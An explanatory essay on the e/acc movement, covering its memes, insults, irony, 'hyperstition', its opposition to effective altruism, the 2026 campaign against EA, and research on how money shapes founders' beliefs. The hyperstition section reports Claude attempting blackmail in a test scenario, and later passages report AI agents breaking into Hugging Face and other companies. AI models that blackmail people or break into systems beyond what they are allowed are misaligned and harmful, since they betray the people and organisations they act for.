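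Grace's theory predicts this much attention to one man, since journalists who need an accelerationist already know to call him. But a large movement with one obvious spokesman would look much the same from outside. Interviews with new e/accs who had joined since 2024 would be better evidence that the movement is still active.

### A map of AI Twitter

Matt Brooks, a software entrepreneur, tried to find the groups in the AI debate without starting from their labels. He began with about 50 Twitter accounts that he considered firmly focused on high-quality discussion of AI. He used data on who follows whom to add more accounts and rank them, giving more weight to follows from influential accounts. An AI model scored each account's relevance to AI based on up to 1,000 of its tweets, which kept generally popular accounts from crowding out the specialists. He removed organisations and anyone with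 more than 300,000 followers.

Brooks collected about 400,000 tweets posted after 1 March 2023 from the top 740 or so accounts. He took at most the latest 1,000 from each, with a median of 479 per account. An AI model summarised each person's views, and Brooks used the summaries to sort the accounts into five groups. The table uses his names for the groups. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

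| Group | Main beliefs |
|---|---|
| Pragmatic Safety Establishment | AGI will arrive within 5–10 years and could be catastrophic, but good institutions and engineering can make it safe. |
| High P(doom)ers | Superintelligence kills everyone by default, so countries should agree to stop building it now. |
| Frontier Capability Maximizers | More computing power, data and better algorithms will produce AGI. Responsible developers should get there first and solve safety along the way. |
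| Open Source Democratizers | The danger is a few companies controlling AI. Openness makes it safer, and governments should regulate its uses, not the technology. |
| Paradigm Skeptics | Language models won't lead to AGI, and the harms they already cause deserve more attention. |

None of the five groups is e/acc. The optimists fall into at least two of them, the Capability Maximizers and the Open Source Democratizers. The Maximizers hope that a responsible company will reach AGI first and keep control of it, which is the outcome the Democratizers fear. An optimist who thinks of AI as a normal technology might fall among the Skeptics.

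Brooks found no e/acc group, but this only weakly supports Grace because his method could easily have missed one. He chose the first 50 accounts by hand from people he considered serious, and a network built outwards from them may never reach accounts that mostly post memes. His limit on followers excludes Andreessen and LeCun. He also used each account's latest tweets, so the most prolific posters' tweets cover only a recent period, after e/acc had faded.

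The grouping is also uncertain. Brooks presented the work as exploratory and reported no check of the AI's summaries against human readings or against what the account holders say they believe. Another model, or the same one run again, might have produced a different number of groups.

Even a perfect version of the map wouldn't show that people in a group influence one another. Brooks sorted accounts by their views, so the members of each group were bound to have similar ones. His data could also show whether they mostly follow one another. To find out whether following came before agreement, he would also need the dates when they started following one another, which Twitter doesn't publish.

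## How do memes and labels reinforce optimism about AI?

Accelerationists met mainly on Twitter, so if they shaped one another's beliefs, they probably did much of it through memes (phrases, jokes and images that people copy from one another). Verdon, a founder of e/acc, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in December 2023 that he had wanted to "engineer a movement of viral optimism" (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). He and his friends designed posts for "high memetic fitness", meaning that people would pass them on, and he has called e/acc itself "a memetic optimism virus".

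A post can spread well without being true. Verdon would presumably agree, since he thinks pessimism about technology was already spreading that way by early 2022. He saw e/acc as a way to restore the balance.

### Labels

Someone who adds "e/acc" to their Twitter name attaches it to everything they post, including posts unrelated to AI. The New Atlantis calls adding the label a sign of solidarity. Ruby Justice Thelot, a design and media theorist quoted by Santiago Cortés, compares it to naming your university in your profile, because people like to be associated with something that reflects well on them. Daniel Bashir, a machine-learning engineer, told Cortés that the people most aligned with e/acc tie their identities closely to being "builders" or founders. For them, doubts about e/acc could feel like doubts about their own careers.

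A label also makes it harder to change one's mind privately. If a founder with "e/acc" in his profile name starts to worry about AI, he can delete the label, which his followers and investors may notice, or keep it and say nothing.

People are harder to sway once they have committed to a position. In a 1955 experiment by Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, people compared the lengths of lines while others in their group gave wrong answers. Those who had first written down their own answers went along with the group much less often. Commitment helped people keep a correct judgement here, but it could just as well help them keep a mistaken one. It could also help an accelerationist resist pressure from pessimists.

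The e/acc label probably commits people less than most labels do. Verdon told Fridman that anyone who dislikes part of e/acc can "fork" it, a programmers' term for starting a separate version of a project. He counts Buterin's d/acc as a fork. Someone with doubts could therefore switch labels without seeming to join the other side.

Verdon is a better example of how a public identity can change someone. At first he thought of Beff Jezos as a character who expressed slightly more extreme versions of Verdon's own thoughts. Then people who had met him insisted that he really was Beff, and the two identities began to merge in his mind even before Forbes revealed who he was. He also believes that restricting what people say restricts what they think. He offers this as an argument for anonymous accounts, but it applies equally to someone who posts as an e/acc under their own name and feels they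 have to sound like one.

### Insults

In July 2022, the founders Jezos and bayeslord were already calling their opponents "AGI alarmists" and accusing them of "fear-mongering". "Doomer" and "decel" became the standard insults. Others include "safetycel", which borrows its ending from "incel", and bayeslord's "apocalyptoids". Verdon has also described a "decel mind virus", likening his opponents' views to an infection.

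Insults like "decel" discourage people from expressing views that the group hasn't yet discussed. An engineer at a start-up might wonder whether a new model needs another month of testing, but keep quiet because she has heard her colleagues laugh at decels. If four others have the same doubt and also keep quiet, all five will think they are alone. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and it can make a group look unanimous when it isn't.

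The insults also group together people whose views differ in important ways. "Doomer" covers both someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% and someone who puts it at 95%. "Decel" covers both someone who wants safety tests and someone who wants a ban. A person with a moderate view then has to start by explaining that they don't hold an extreme one.

The writer Aella advertised PLZDONTKILLUS, a free one-month residency for people who worry about AI and like making videos. Clarke quotes the replies in *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*. Andreessen called AI doomerism a "Berkeley lifestyle grift" paid for with "dark money". Verdon accused doomers of running "psyop factories", which he called evil. Both attacked the motives and methods of people who fear AI rather than their arguments.

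It is hard to know how much these attacks affect anyone. Verdon believes that many AI executives "really cared" what his community thought of their decisions, but he has an obvious interest in saying so. Insults can also backfire. The New Atlantis reports that Grimes told the founders in March 2023 that they were "freaking people out" and driving non-profits to push for regulation. The columnist Ezra Klein, quoted in Fortune, similarly predicted that contempt would turn people against the politics of growth. The same insult might therefore discourage members from dissenting and also alienate outsiders.

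### What Twitter rewards

Twitter's likes and shares give people a reason to keep posting insults. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues tested whether this feedback trains people to express moral outrage, which combines anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong with blame or a wish to punish. They trained a program on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise outrage, then ran it on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the rest about a passenger whom United Airlines had forcibly removed from a plane.

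The researchers compared the likes and shares that each person's outraged tweets received on one day with how much outrage the person expressed the next. They adjusted for how often people tweeted, how many followers they had and how much feedback their other tweets received. When feedback on outraged tweets doubled, people expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day. The effect is small, though it could add up over hundreds of posts. It was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked.

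People also copied those around them. Users in ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage than their own politics would predict, and they responded less to likes and shares. Brady and colleagues then ran two experiments with 240 people on a simulated Twitter, and the results supported both explanations.

An accelerationist who gets more likes for mocking doomers than for explaining computer chips might learn to mock doomers. According to Santiago Cortés, Verdon said something similar about himself when he told Forbes that he was "just a gentle Canadian" and that Beff's intensity was "what gets algorithmically amplified". But Brady and colleagues measured what people posted, and someone can learn to sound angrier without becoming more certain. In a later Twitter survey, Brady, Luo and colleagues found that readers thought tweeters were more outraged than the tweeters themselves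 reported. Accelerationists and pessimists may therefore both overestimate how much the other side hates them.

Twitter, now X, also chooses which posts people see. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared its ranked feed with a chronological feed of posts from the same accounts. The ranked feed contained more emotional posts and more hostility towards the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side.

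*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found that the posts X promoted tended to clash with users' stated values, while posts from accounts they followed tended to match them. The study recruited 715 Americans who used X in September and October 2024 and recorded their feeds with a browser extension. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but seemed to have an outsized influence on the feed. People often reply to posts that annoy them, and X took a reply as a sign of interest. The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch. X's former head of product confirmed that the feed once favoured replies, but said X had since given far more weight to replies to friends, and that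 this had sharply reduced ragebait.

None of these researchers studied accelerationists, and most of their evidence concerns party politics. If the findings carry over, a pessimist who argued with a rude e/acc meme in 2023 or 2024 would have seen more like it afterwards. That might help explain why e/acc looked like a large movement to its opponents even though Katja Grace could hardly find any members.

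### Irony

When Fridman asked whether e/acc was a cult, Verdon answered that it was fun and rebellious. He said its members talk about thermodynamics as their god and sometimes do "cult-like things", but without ceremonies or robes. He called this style "meta-irony", in which nobody is quite sure whether the speaker is serious. On Twitter he has described e/acc as both "a meta-religion" and "not a cult".

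Irony lets people make a claim without having to defend it. Someone who posts that the universe wants humanity to build AI can treat the post as sincere if readers agree, or call it a joke and accuse them of having no sense of humour if they object. Irony also makes it easier to join these communities, because a newcomer can share a meme without deciding whether they believe it. After they have shared many memes, their friends may assume they believe the claims, and they may start to assume so too.

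Verdon has said that he used humour deliberately. He told Fridman that e/acc grew "under the radar" at first because its founders hid what they saw as deep truths inside jokes. He explained that serious people who care about their status find it very hard to argue with a cartoon frog. Humour of this kind would protect an argument from criticism whether or not the argument was sound. Verdon agreed that humour can make a discussion less rigorous, and said the movement had become big enough for serious debates.

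Research on satire suggests that irony may be better at holding a group together than at persuading anyone. In "The Irony of Satire" (2009), Heather LaMarre and colleagues showed 332 people a clip of Stephen Colbert, a comedian who was then playing a conservative pundit. Liberals and conservatives found him equally funny. But conservatives were more likely to think he was only pretending to joke and meant what he said, while liberals were more likely to think he was mocking conservative views.

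An e/acc meme could work in the same way. Someone who wants machines to replace humanity can take a joke about the end of biological life seriously, while someone who just wants better medicine can laugh at it. Both can share it without discovering how much they disagree. This would explain how e/accs could have so many memes in common even though the few whom Grace had met each held unusual views.

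### Hyperstition

Hyperstition is the idea that believing in a future helps to bring it about. Zoda (2021) traces the term to a 1990s collective around Nick Land at the University of Warwick. Verdon used the idea to explain his optimism to Fridman, saying that people who expect a better future, and think they can help create it, make it more likely. He called the "doom mindset" a fundamentally destructive force because it does the reverse. In *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, the investor Joe Lonsdale puts the idea more simply, saying that societies work towards the stories they tell about themselves. He credits the science fiction of fifty years ago with inspiring the people who built the space and digital ages, and blames later dystopian stories for souring the public on technology. He calls e/acc "the antidote".

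A belief can come true because people hold it. The sociologist Robert Merton, who popularised the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, gave the example of a financially sound bank that collapses because its customers believe it is about to. Similarly, a start-up can succeed because confident investors pay for engineers whose work proves them right. But this only happens where the outcome depends on what people believe. Engineers' confidence won't keep a bridge up, and a warning that the bridge is cracking may save it by getting someone to repair it.

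AI resembles the bank in some ways and the bridge in others. Optimism can attract money and talented people, but it can't stop a badly trained system from pursuing the wrong goal. Fear might help prevent that, and Verdon comes close to saying so. When Fridman suggested that the threat of death could motivate people to make AI safe, Verdon replied that "anxiety is good", and he also said a sense of urgency helps people make progress.

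Hyperstition is a powerful social mechanism because it makes doubt seem like sabotage. If pessimism causes bad futures, someone who warns about AI does harm even if their evidence is good. Members then have a reason to discourage doubts, and perhaps to avoid thinking about them, whether or not AI is dangerous.

People outside e/acc use a narrower version of the argument. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. He wrote the essay to set out the dangers of AI, so he clearly doesn't think discussing them is harmful. It is also more plausible that people will give up if they think doom is certain than if they think it is possible.

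AI has also given hyperstition a literal meaning. Language models learn from human writing, so stories about evil AI might teach them to behave badly. In 2026 Anthropic suggested that such text had led its model Claude to attempt blackmail in a fictional test scenario. According to *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, many large accounts on X took this to mean that people who write about misaligned AI are the root cause of it. There is some evidence for the weaker claim that such writing contributes to bad behavior. When Tice and colleagues (2026) removed almost all discussion of AI from a small model's training text, the model behaved only modestly better. Adding positive stories about AI helped much more. If that holds for larger models, developers can deal with the problem by changing the training data, without anyone having to stop writing about the risks.

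### Do the memes change anyone's mind?

Memes and labels might help people who already share a view find one another, without persuading many others. The Turing Church blogger, for example, already held e/acc's views when he adopted the label. E/acc memes also drew little attention until ChatGPT gave far more people a reason to care about AI, which fits this explanation.

This is probably the best explanation of why most people adopted the label. But memes can change what people are willing to say without changing what they believe, because members learn from them which opinions get applause and which get laughed at. Brady and colleagues' findings support that kind of influence much better than they support a change in belief.

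Pessimists have memes too. Some campaigners for a pause in AI development put a pause symbol in their Twitter names, and people in the AI safety community share their p(doom) figures as a sign of group identity. A cartoon popular among them shows a language model as a tentacled monster wearing a smiley mask. The existence of e/acc memes therefore doesn't show that optimists are more likely to conform than pessimists.

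Archived Twitter profiles could help show whether the two sides' labels have different effects. Researchers could find out when people added "e/acc" or a pause symbol, then compare their earlier and later posts with those of similar people who never used a label. If people's views hardened only after they added a label, that would suggest the label reinforced their views as well as advertising them. An experiment could test the memes by showing undecided people the same argument in plain words, as a joke, or alongside an insult. Researchers would then ask each person privately for their p(doom), and separately what they would be willing to post under their own name. If e/acc memes changed the public answers but not the private ones, they would be discouraging people from expressing doubts they still held.

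## Why does opposition to effective altruism hold accelerationists together?

Accelerationists disagree about whether machines should replace people, whether anyone should be able to download the most powerful models, and how much the race with China matters. They agree much more readily that effective altruism is a bad influence. That may be enough to hold a movement together, because people can share an opponent even when they want different futures.

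### A movement named after its opponent

Even e/acc's name is a joke that makes no sense without EA. In her New Atlantis essay on e/acc, Nadia Asparouhova thought the movement was clearer about what it opposed, chiefly AI safety and EA, than about what it supported. She found no agenda in it. Jezos called it a "meta philosophy", which leaves plenty of room for disagreement.

Effective altruism made a good opponent for accelerationists partly because the two groups are so similar. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which effective altruists were 32 years old on average, highly educated and more than two-thirds male. Many of them work at the leading AI companies. Nobody has surveyed e/accs, but the tech workers at their parties were probably not very different, and both movements expect AI to become extremely powerful.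 Freud called hostility between near neighbours the "narcissism of small differences". Trade unions and artists also want limits on AI, but they differ so visibly from San Francisco software engineers that accelerationists probably have less need to distinguish themselves from them.

E/accs had more in common than opposition to EA. Asparouhova traces the movement to engineers at large tech companies who talked online during the pandemic and felt crushed by bureaucracy. Jezos wanted to give them "an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes". At first, then, they were rebelling against their employers' culture as much as against EA, and someone could join because they liked being seen as a hero.

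### From FTX to the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

E/acc was about six months old when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the public face of EA and one of its biggest donors, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that EA had grown steadily until then and had several difficult years afterward. In *Effective obfuscation*, Molly White writes that people outside Silicon Valley began to hear about EA through Bankman-Fried's rise and fall. Accelerationists could now call EA dishonest as well as mistaken. The fraud was a good reason to doubt EA's judgement of people, but it wasn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

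Andreessen widened the attack in a June 2023 essay that borrowed an old account of Prohibition. In that account, Baptists supported the alcohol ban on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported it because they could profit from illegal sales. He compared sincere believers in AI risk to the Baptists, and executives who would profit from regulation to the bootleggers. He also complained that professional AI safety experts are "paid to be doomers".

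Andreessen's October manifesto listed about a dozen names for what he considered a 60-year campaign against technology, including "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "de-growth". He also counted stagnation, bureaucracy, socialism and monopolies as enemies. He didn't name EA, and some of the people he grouped together dislike one another. Tech ethics researchers, for example, often accuse EA of ignoring AI's current harms. But a long list suits a broad coalition, because readers only have to dislike one thing on it. Andreessen wrote that his enemies were bad ideas rather than bad people, but later attacks on EA mostly dropped that distinction.

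A month later, on 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the four directors responsible had ties to EA, and accelerationists quickly called the removal an EA coup. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Emmett Shear, who ran the company for part of that time, said the directors hadn't acted over any specific disagreement about safety, but his statement did little to change accelerationists' view. White thinks these events brought e/acc into the mainstream. She also objects to how often people then described the whole AI debate as a contest between EA and e/acc, because this leaves out everyone who rejects both.

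David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's AI adviser, argued on X in November 2025 that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" paid for by EA billionaires had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks cited polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries also differ in their recent economic growth and in what their newspapers may print, so comparing them can't show that donors caused the gap in opinion.

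### The campaign of September 2026

By September 2026 accelerationists had allies in government, but they also had reason to worry. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. A week after the companies disclosed the break-in, 1,300 employees of American AI laboratories signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow down automated AI development. Then Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off a wave of public alarm. David Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

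Sacks also hosts the podcast *All-In* with three other investors. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that they described the alarm as a coordinated "psyop" connected to the election season and the growing threat from open-source AI. On Monday 14 September, Trump called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy". The same day, he telephoned the *All-In* summit in Los Angeles during a live interview with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. Trump told thousands of executives, investors and founders over a speakerphone that the robots would not be taking over.

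At about the same time, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, quotes Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, telling Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Forlini adds that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused EA of "sanctimonious rhetoric" intended to "strong arm" the military. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, says the department's post started the conflict and was seemingly unprompted. Something probably did prompt it, because Anthropic, the AI company with the best-known links to EA, had already fallen out with the administration that year.

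The post was part of a pattern. On 17 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. E/acc's founders had done the same four years earlier, using a few pseudonymous accounts and drawing a couple of hundred likes.

A week later, the campaign was targeting Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, describe a memo they obtained that was circulating in the White House. Its author, an outside political adviser to Trump, claimed that EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families", a reference to some effective altruists' concern for shrimp welfare. The memo named Amodei as one of the people who built EA's network. Under the heading "The Anthropic knot", it also listed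 his sister Daniela, the company's president, and her husband, Holden Karnofsky, who once ran a large EA-linked philanthropy and now works at Anthropic.

These ties are real, though the Amodeis play them down. Scribner notes that Time magazine found deep EA connections among Anthropic's early staff and funders. Daniela Amodei has said that she doesn't identify with the term, and Dario Amodei has insisted that he isn't a member. Trump's allies concentrated on Dario Amodei even though Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also called for slower development after the summer's break-ins. He was the one they could most easily connect to EA, which suggests that they objected to more than the slowdown. But his politics also made him what Curi and Caputo's sources considered an easy foil, so it is hard to say how much EA mattered by itself.

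The memo also shows how little allies need to have in common. It accuses EA of putting "possible machine minds over Americans". Yet the founders of e/acc, which also opposes EA, wrote in 2022 that they had no particular allegiance to biological life, which goes further than most effective altruists would.

That side is now a fairly tight social circle. According to *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026), Sacks co-chairs the president's science council, and its members include Andreessen and David Friedberg, who hosts *All-In* with Sacks.

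### How a shared enemy brings people together

Psychologists have found that people need very little reason to take sides. In 1971 Henri Tajfel and colleagues told 48 schoolboys from Bristol that they had been sorted by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, but had actually assigned them at random. Each boy then divided points, worth small amounts of money, between two others he knew only by code number and group, and gained nothing himself.

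On one page, for example, a boy chose how many points to give a boy in his own group and a boy in the other group. The options ranged from 19 for his own group and 25 for the other to 7 for his own and 1 for the other. Choosing 19 and 25 earned his group the most, but the boys often gave up some of their own group's points to get more than the other group. An accelerationist who thinks this way might prefer a bad law that effective altruists hate to a better one that they support.

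A shared dislike can also start a friendship. In a 2006 study by Jennifer Bosson and colleagues, people listened to a recorded conversation and noted one thing they liked and one thing they disliked about a man in it. The researchers then told them that a stranger shared one of these opinions. People with weak opinions felt closer to the stranger if they shared the dislike rather than the like, but for people with strong opinions it made no difference which they shared.

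This fits the founders' own story, since Jezos and his friends bonded by mocking EA. The finding also suggests that jokes about EA may be most effective at recruiting people who have no firm view of it, such as a founder who knows little about EA beyond Bankman-Fried.

Neither experiment closely resembles a political movement. Tajfel's boys favoured their own group, which isn't the same as hating the other one, and they had almost nothing but group membership to base their choices on. Bosson's participants felt closer to a stranger for a few minutes. Neither study tested whether having an opponent changes what people believe about the world, such as how likely an AI catastrophe is.

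Disagreement over policy could also explain this opposition. EA donors pay for campaigns in favour of laws that accelerationists think harmful, so accelerationists would have good reason to oppose EA even if they felt no loyalty to one another. If policy were the only reason, we would expect them to ignore EA views that don't affect it. The White House memo, however, attacks veganism and concern for animals, which have nothing to do with AI regulation. This could be a sign of hostility to effective altruists as a group, or the memo's author may simply have thought that mentioning shrimp would get Trump's attention.

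### Testing the idea

If a common enemy holds accelerationists together, they should agree about EA more than they agree about policy. Suppose 90% of them dislike EA, but only 55% want companies to release their most powerful models openly and 50% want to restrict chip sales to China. That result would fit the common-enemy explanation, but it could also arise if people joined because they already disliked EA and never influenced one another. Researchers should therefore also survey techno-optimists who have never used the e/acc label, and ask people in the AI safety community the equivalent questions about accelerationists. The existing evidence is limited to one informal poll, in which e/accs split between left and right, and Katja Grace's impressions of the few she had met.

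An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could describe one proposal, such as testing new models for their ability to help make biological weapons, and tell half of the participants that it came from an EA-funded institute and the other half that it came from a group of engineers. If accelerationists liked the proposal much less when it was attributed to the institute, they would be reacting partly to its source. Some of that reaction could be reasonable, since people often know too little about a proposal to judge it without considering who supports it.

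Something similar has happened outside the laboratory. Humans First, a conservative campaign for AI safety, published a letter in which more than 60 Trump loyalists, including the former White House strategist Steve Bannon, asked the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before their release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that effective altruists had a part in the group's origins, and that some Trump allies therefore wondered whether it was "astroturf", a fake grassroots campaign. Hidden donors would be a fair concern. But Bannon is clearly not an effective altruist, and we can't tell from the group's origins whether approving models in advance would work.

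Another test is when people add "e/acc" to their profiles. If opposition to EA drives the movement, they should do so more when EA is in the news, as it was in November 2023 and September 2026, than when a company releases an impressive model. Counts of new labels before and after the Defense Department's post would help, though the threat of regulation in the same weeks could also revive the label.

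Some critics of effective altruism (EA) haven't become accelerationists, so a shared enemy clearly isn't enough by itself to hold people together. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) attacks EA from the socialist left, and Gyauch-Lewis argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced EA because it justified their hoarding of wealth. One Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy". A shared enemy probably unites only people who already meet one another and have some interest in common, as the *All-In* investors do.

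### Who pays for the warnings?

The insults reflect a serious complaint that a few donors fund much of the work on AI risk. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who studies tech culture, has mapped hundreds of organisations that promote strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. Roytburg reports that she traces much of their money to a handful of people linked to EA, and estimates that these donors have given more than $1 billion to study or reduce existential risk from AI. Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which has since become Coefficient Giving, is by far the largest donor. Weiss-Blatt concludes that the field is a top-down movement rather than a grassroots one.

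If she is right, the number of organisations that warn about AI is a poor guide to how many people have independently concluded that it is dangerous. A politician who hears the same advice from a think tank, a campaign group and a university centre ought to know if one foundation pays all three. This is the strongest part of the critics' case, and it would hold even if everyone involved were sincere.

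Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion figure covers research as well as campaigning, so it doesn't establish Sacks's claim that the money is for propaganda. Some of Open Philanthropy's grants paid for technical work at AI companies, and the foundation told Roytburg that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks and that much of its other funding goes to scientific progress. Weiss-Blatt's list of donors also includes Vitalik Buterin, who wrote *My techno-optimism*, so a category that puts him among the doomers is probably too broad. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the news agency AFP, in an article carried by eNCA, that global health and development has for many years received much more EA money than AI has.

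The most detailed attempt to show coordination is *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. Wang investigated Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, the two non-profits that helped organise *Pacing the Frontier*. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, spoke at an EA conference in 2016 and later became a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. Encode's donors include funders from the same network.

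Some of Wang's links are much weaker. He counts it against Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, that he worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder Wang calls an effective altruist. But the institute belongs to progress studies, a movement to defend technological progress, so Wang's method could link even techno-optimists to a plot against technology. Wang does show that people with EA backgrounds helped to organise the letter. But he doesn't explain why 1,300 people who build AI for a living signed it, many of them against their own financial interests.

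In reply, Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that even AI developers see a few-percent chance of human extinction, and that the fact that some rich people agree "isn't an argument against it". He is right that the donors' wealth doesn't refute the argument. But funding can affect which experiments people run and which results they publicise, so readers have a reason to check the work more carefully. They have the same reason to check Sacks's claims, because he invests in technology companies.

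### A minority movement and a majority worry

Other critics call the campaign a distraction. Forlini describes the attacks on EA as a way to discredit public anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. She cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans, which would be more than 150 million adults, thought that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work helped to inspire EA, estimates that the movement has tens of thousands of people worldwide. Singer (2026), *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, also cites a poll in which more than two-thirds of Americans were concerned about the speed of AI development, and argues that the administration is the one out of step.

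Sacks could answer that the polls prove his point, because the donors' message has got through. Adelstein had a good reply to this in 2025, which was that most people worried about cheating, bias and losing their jobs rather than the fears the billionaires talked about. The Politico poll weakens that reply, since a majority now shares the fear that EA donors did the most to promote. But between Adelstein's reply and the poll, AI agents had broken into real companies and the heads of the leading laboratories had asked for a slowdown, so people could have become frightened by reading the news.

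The campaign doesn't seem to have reassured the Americans in these polls. Forlini reports that hostility to AI grew after it began, but the break-ins were still making headlines in those weeks, so the attacks on EA may have had little effect either way. Few of the Americans polled are likely to think of themselves as effective altruists, and insulting EA gives them no reason to feel safer. The insult is more likely to influence people in the AI industry, who know what the label means and don't want it applied to them.

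## Do money and investor circles shape what founders believe about AI risk?

Andreessen complains that AI safety experts are paid to be doomers, but his own firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), owns stakes in many AI companies, which could lose value under strict regulation. This may affect how much his confidence should count, though it doesn't make his arguments wrong.

People with a financial stake in AI might sound more optimistic about its risks for three reasons. Optimists may be more likely to start and fund AI companies (sorting). A stake may change what people believe through **motivated reasoning**, which is judging evidence more favourably when it supports a conclusion one wants to be true. Or people with a stake may keep their doubts and change only what they say. If a founder tells a conference that the risk from AI is negligible, her audience can't tell from the speech whether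 she has thought so since university, came to believe it after raising money, or privately puts the risk at 10% and doesn't want her investors to know.

### Optimists who start companies

Founders tend to be very optimistic about their own businesses. In 1988 Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg published a survey of 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners. Of these, 81% put their chances of success at 7 in 10 or better, and a third said they were certain to succeed. Only 39% thought a business like theirs had chances that good.

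The owners had already started their businesses when they answered, so ownership itself might have made them hopeful. In 2014, Christopher Dawson and colleagues separated this effect from the tendency of hopeful people to become self-employed. They used a British survey that followed the same people for years, and compared people's forecasts of their own finances with what happened next. Employees who later became self-employed were already more overoptimistic than those who never did, and they became more so once they worked for themselves.

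This applies only partly to AI, because expecting to get rich is different from expecting AI to be safe. The owners in Cooper's study were also much more confident in their own businesses than in similar ones. A founder with that optimism might think AI very dangerous in other people's hands and safe in her own. That describes the heads of some leading laboratories better than Andreessen.

Beliefs about AI probably also have some direct effect on who starts AI companies, since few people who expect AI to kill everyone will start a company to speed it up. But this sorting is far from complete, since people who feared AI helped found both OpenAI and Anthropic.

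### How a stake changes beliefs

To show that a stake changes beliefs, researchers have to assign stakes at random, because people may otherwise choose a side they already agree with. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) paired up 98 business students and made one student in each pair the plaintiff and the other the defendant in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Both read the same 27 pages about the case and guessed how much a judge had awarded, and they were rewarded for guessing well. On average, plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than defendants.

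The researchers asked some of the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing. Among these pairs, the gap fell to $4,676, and 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. Telling people about the bias had made no difference in earlier experiments, because they expected their opponents to be biased but not themselves. In their review of this research, *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) conclude that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. If so, an investor who has read a lot about AI risk may be no less biased than one who has read nothing.

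Some economists doubt that self-serving bias is so common. Kaplan and Ruffle, in *The Self‐serving Bias and Beliefs about Rationality*, argue that most earlier experiments confused it with strategic behavior, and they found very limited support for it after controlling for this. But they measured beliefs about how rational other people are, which may be less prone to bias than beliefs about one's own case.

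In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) looked for the effect outside the laboratory. They surveyed 473 people at four international debating competitions, where organisers randomly assign each debater to argue for or against a motion. After 15 minutes' preparation, but before the debate began, the debaters judged whether factual statements were true. Each statement, if true, would help one side. The researchers paid for accuracy to give debaters a reason to report their real opinions, but the two sides' beliefs still differed by 7.2 percentage points, each leaning towards the answers that helped it. Their predictions of which side would win the same debate in other rooms also differed, by 5.9 points.

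An hour of listening to the other side did little to bring the debaters' views closer, and raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. Experienced debaters were less biased about the facts but just as overconfident in their side. Debaters whose beliefs matched their assigned side also scored higher. A founder who believes her pitch may likewise raise more money, which would give her an incentive to believe it.

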